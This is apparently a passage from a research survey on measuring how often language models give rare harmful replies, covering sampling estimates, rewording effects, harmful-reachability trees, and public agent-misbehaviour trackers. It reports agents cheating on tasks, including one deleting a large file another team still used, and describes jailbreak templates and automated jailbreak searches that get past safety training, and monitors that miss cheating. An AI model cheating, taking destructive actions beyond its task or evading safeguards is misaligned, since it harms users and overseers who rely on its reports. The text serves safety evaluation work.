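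The comparison left out queries for which plain sampling found nothing harmful, so estimates far below one in 10,000 are largely untested. Some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². Importance sampling can miss kinds of harmful replies that the steered model rarely produces, and its estimate will then usually be too low.

### Rewording and unseen queries

Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the queries 25 times each. The rewordings were not designed as attacks and generally kept the meaning, but they changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of harm was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording, about two million times higher.

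Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the change. But the differences are at least partly real, because when the researchers drew ordinary replies to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies appeared after fewer samples. A chain over prompts would therefore have a very uneven target distribution, in which one version of a question can have almost no weight and another with the same meaning can have a great deal. An auditor also cannot test one version and assume that the result holds for the others.

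Estimates for many queries can still support a forecast. If a deployed model receives n independent queries, the chance that at least one has a probability of harm above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ,

where F(τ) is the share of queries with a probability of harm of at most τ. If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, there is a 63 per cent chance that a batch of 1,000 will include such a query. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 per cent of their 7,725 rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases among the rest.

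The second group contained new rewordings of mostly the same questions, because a random split of 25 versions would have put at least one version of nearly every original question in the group used for estimation. The test therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but it does not show that the method can predict harm from kinds of request that were not in the evaluation. The forecast also assumes that future queries follow the same distribution as the tested ones.

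The experiments covered single questions and models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the importance weights from each turn. The combined weights would vary more with each added turn. If the weights in each turn had a standard deviation equal to their mean and were independent between turns, the average squared weight would double with every turn. After ten turns it would be 1,024 times as large as for constant weights, and the number of conversations needed could rise by a similar factor.

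### Harmful reachability

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, October 2026) lists the most likely replies and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones, instead of drawing replies at random. It defines the harmful reachability of a prompt as the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a fixed length L. Harmful reachability is the same kind of quantity as Q, but for the first L tokens of the reply.

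Listing every continuation is impossible, so their algorithm builds a tree that keeps only the most likely tokens at each position. Suppose a reply begins with "I" 70 per cent of the time, with "Sure" 20 per cent of the time, and with other tokens the remaining 10 per cent. The algorithm keeps the first two. If continuations of "I" are always refusals and continuations of "Sure" are harmful 90 per cent of the time, the harmful replies in the tree have a total probability of 18 per cent. The true figure lies between 18 and 28 per cent, because the discarded branches could be entirely safe or entirely harmful. This range is certain given the model's probabilities, but it still depends on which replies the judge labels harmful.

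Kapoor and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. No model gave a harmful greedy reply, but harmful reachability within the tree was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The hundredfold difference between Llama and Mistral could not be seen from greedy replies alone. Kapoor and colleagues then put the requests into 18 jailbreak templates, which are standard texts meant to get past safety training. The highest reachability over the templates was about 0.91 for the Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama.

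The trees were very small, with at most two tokens kept at each of eight positions, so each held no more than 256 continuations. Eight tokens often cover only the opening of a reply, and a reply that opens by agreeing to help may later turn into a refusal or contain nothing useful. The trees also excluded every unlikely token, so they could miss the rare harmful replies that Angell and colleagues found by drawing 10,000 samples.

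Even so, the measure predicted the results of longer tests. For 540 combinations of request and template per model, Kapoor and colleagues generated 100 full replies and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request, instead of a random one, multiplied the success rate by 2.6 to 7.4.

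Reachability was less reliable for picking a single attack. In one experiment, an automated search against a small DeepSeek model used reachability to decide which candidate prompts to develop, and found a working jailbreak in 73.3 per cent of runs. When reachability also chose the final prompt, that prompt worked in only 31.7 per cent of runs. A prompt with a high score is therefore worth testing further, but the full reply may not be harmful.

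### What public tests of deployed agents measure

The newest public figures for deployed systems measure how often agents misbehave in situations the testers chose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

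The tracker reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent.

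These comparisons are useful, but an average does not show where the failures are. A rate of 4 per cent could come from a model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, or from one that cheats 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. Gray Swan also publishes results for separate environments, which helps to distinguish such cases, but the testers chose the scenarios themselves rather than sampling what users ask agents to do. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how representative they are.

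Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Faisal reports that each version of a scenario ran five times. An agent that cheats in 1 per cent of runs would complete all five without cheating 95 per cent of the time. The detector may miss cases as well. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to monitor agents' recorded reasoning and actions for cheating. They had worked to reduce false alarms, but the monitor could still miss some cheating, so they treat their rates as lower bounds.

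Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions instead use inputs that attackers choose. In the competition of November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3 per cent for the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent for the least. These rates depend on which attacks people thought of and how often they repeated them, so they do not measure how much of the input space is unsafe.

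### No direct test of constrained HMC

No published study appears to have used constrained HMC to sample the inputs that lead a deployed model to harmful outputs. The nearest precedent is *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020), which uses a form of HMC to generate many different adversarial examples for a classifier. It argues that these examples may form a continuous surface and that, with enough samples, their frequencies show the true distribution. But the method targets misclassification and does not hold the output at an exact value.

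*Penalized Nonreversible Langevin for Constrained Sampling* (2026) tests a constrained sampler on the weights, not the inputs, of two small classifiers with 73 and 97 parameters. Angell and colleagues mention a study by Dorman and colleagues that uses MCMC to sample a language model's outputs according to a judge's score. That study's experiments measured the readability of simple stories.

Several claims about mapping an assistant with constrained HMC are therefore extrapolations. The estimate of a few hundred model runs per trajectory applies only to a single differentiable score, not to the probability that a whole reply is harmful. The claim that long trajectories would move a chain across an assistant's preimage is based on experiments that had at most about a thousand unknowns and did not involve a language model.

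Image classifiers often have connected regions, but expecting a chain to move easily among an assistant's harmful prompts for that reason is also an extrapolation. The large effects of rewording suggest that very unlikely strings could separate even two harmful prompts with the same meaning.
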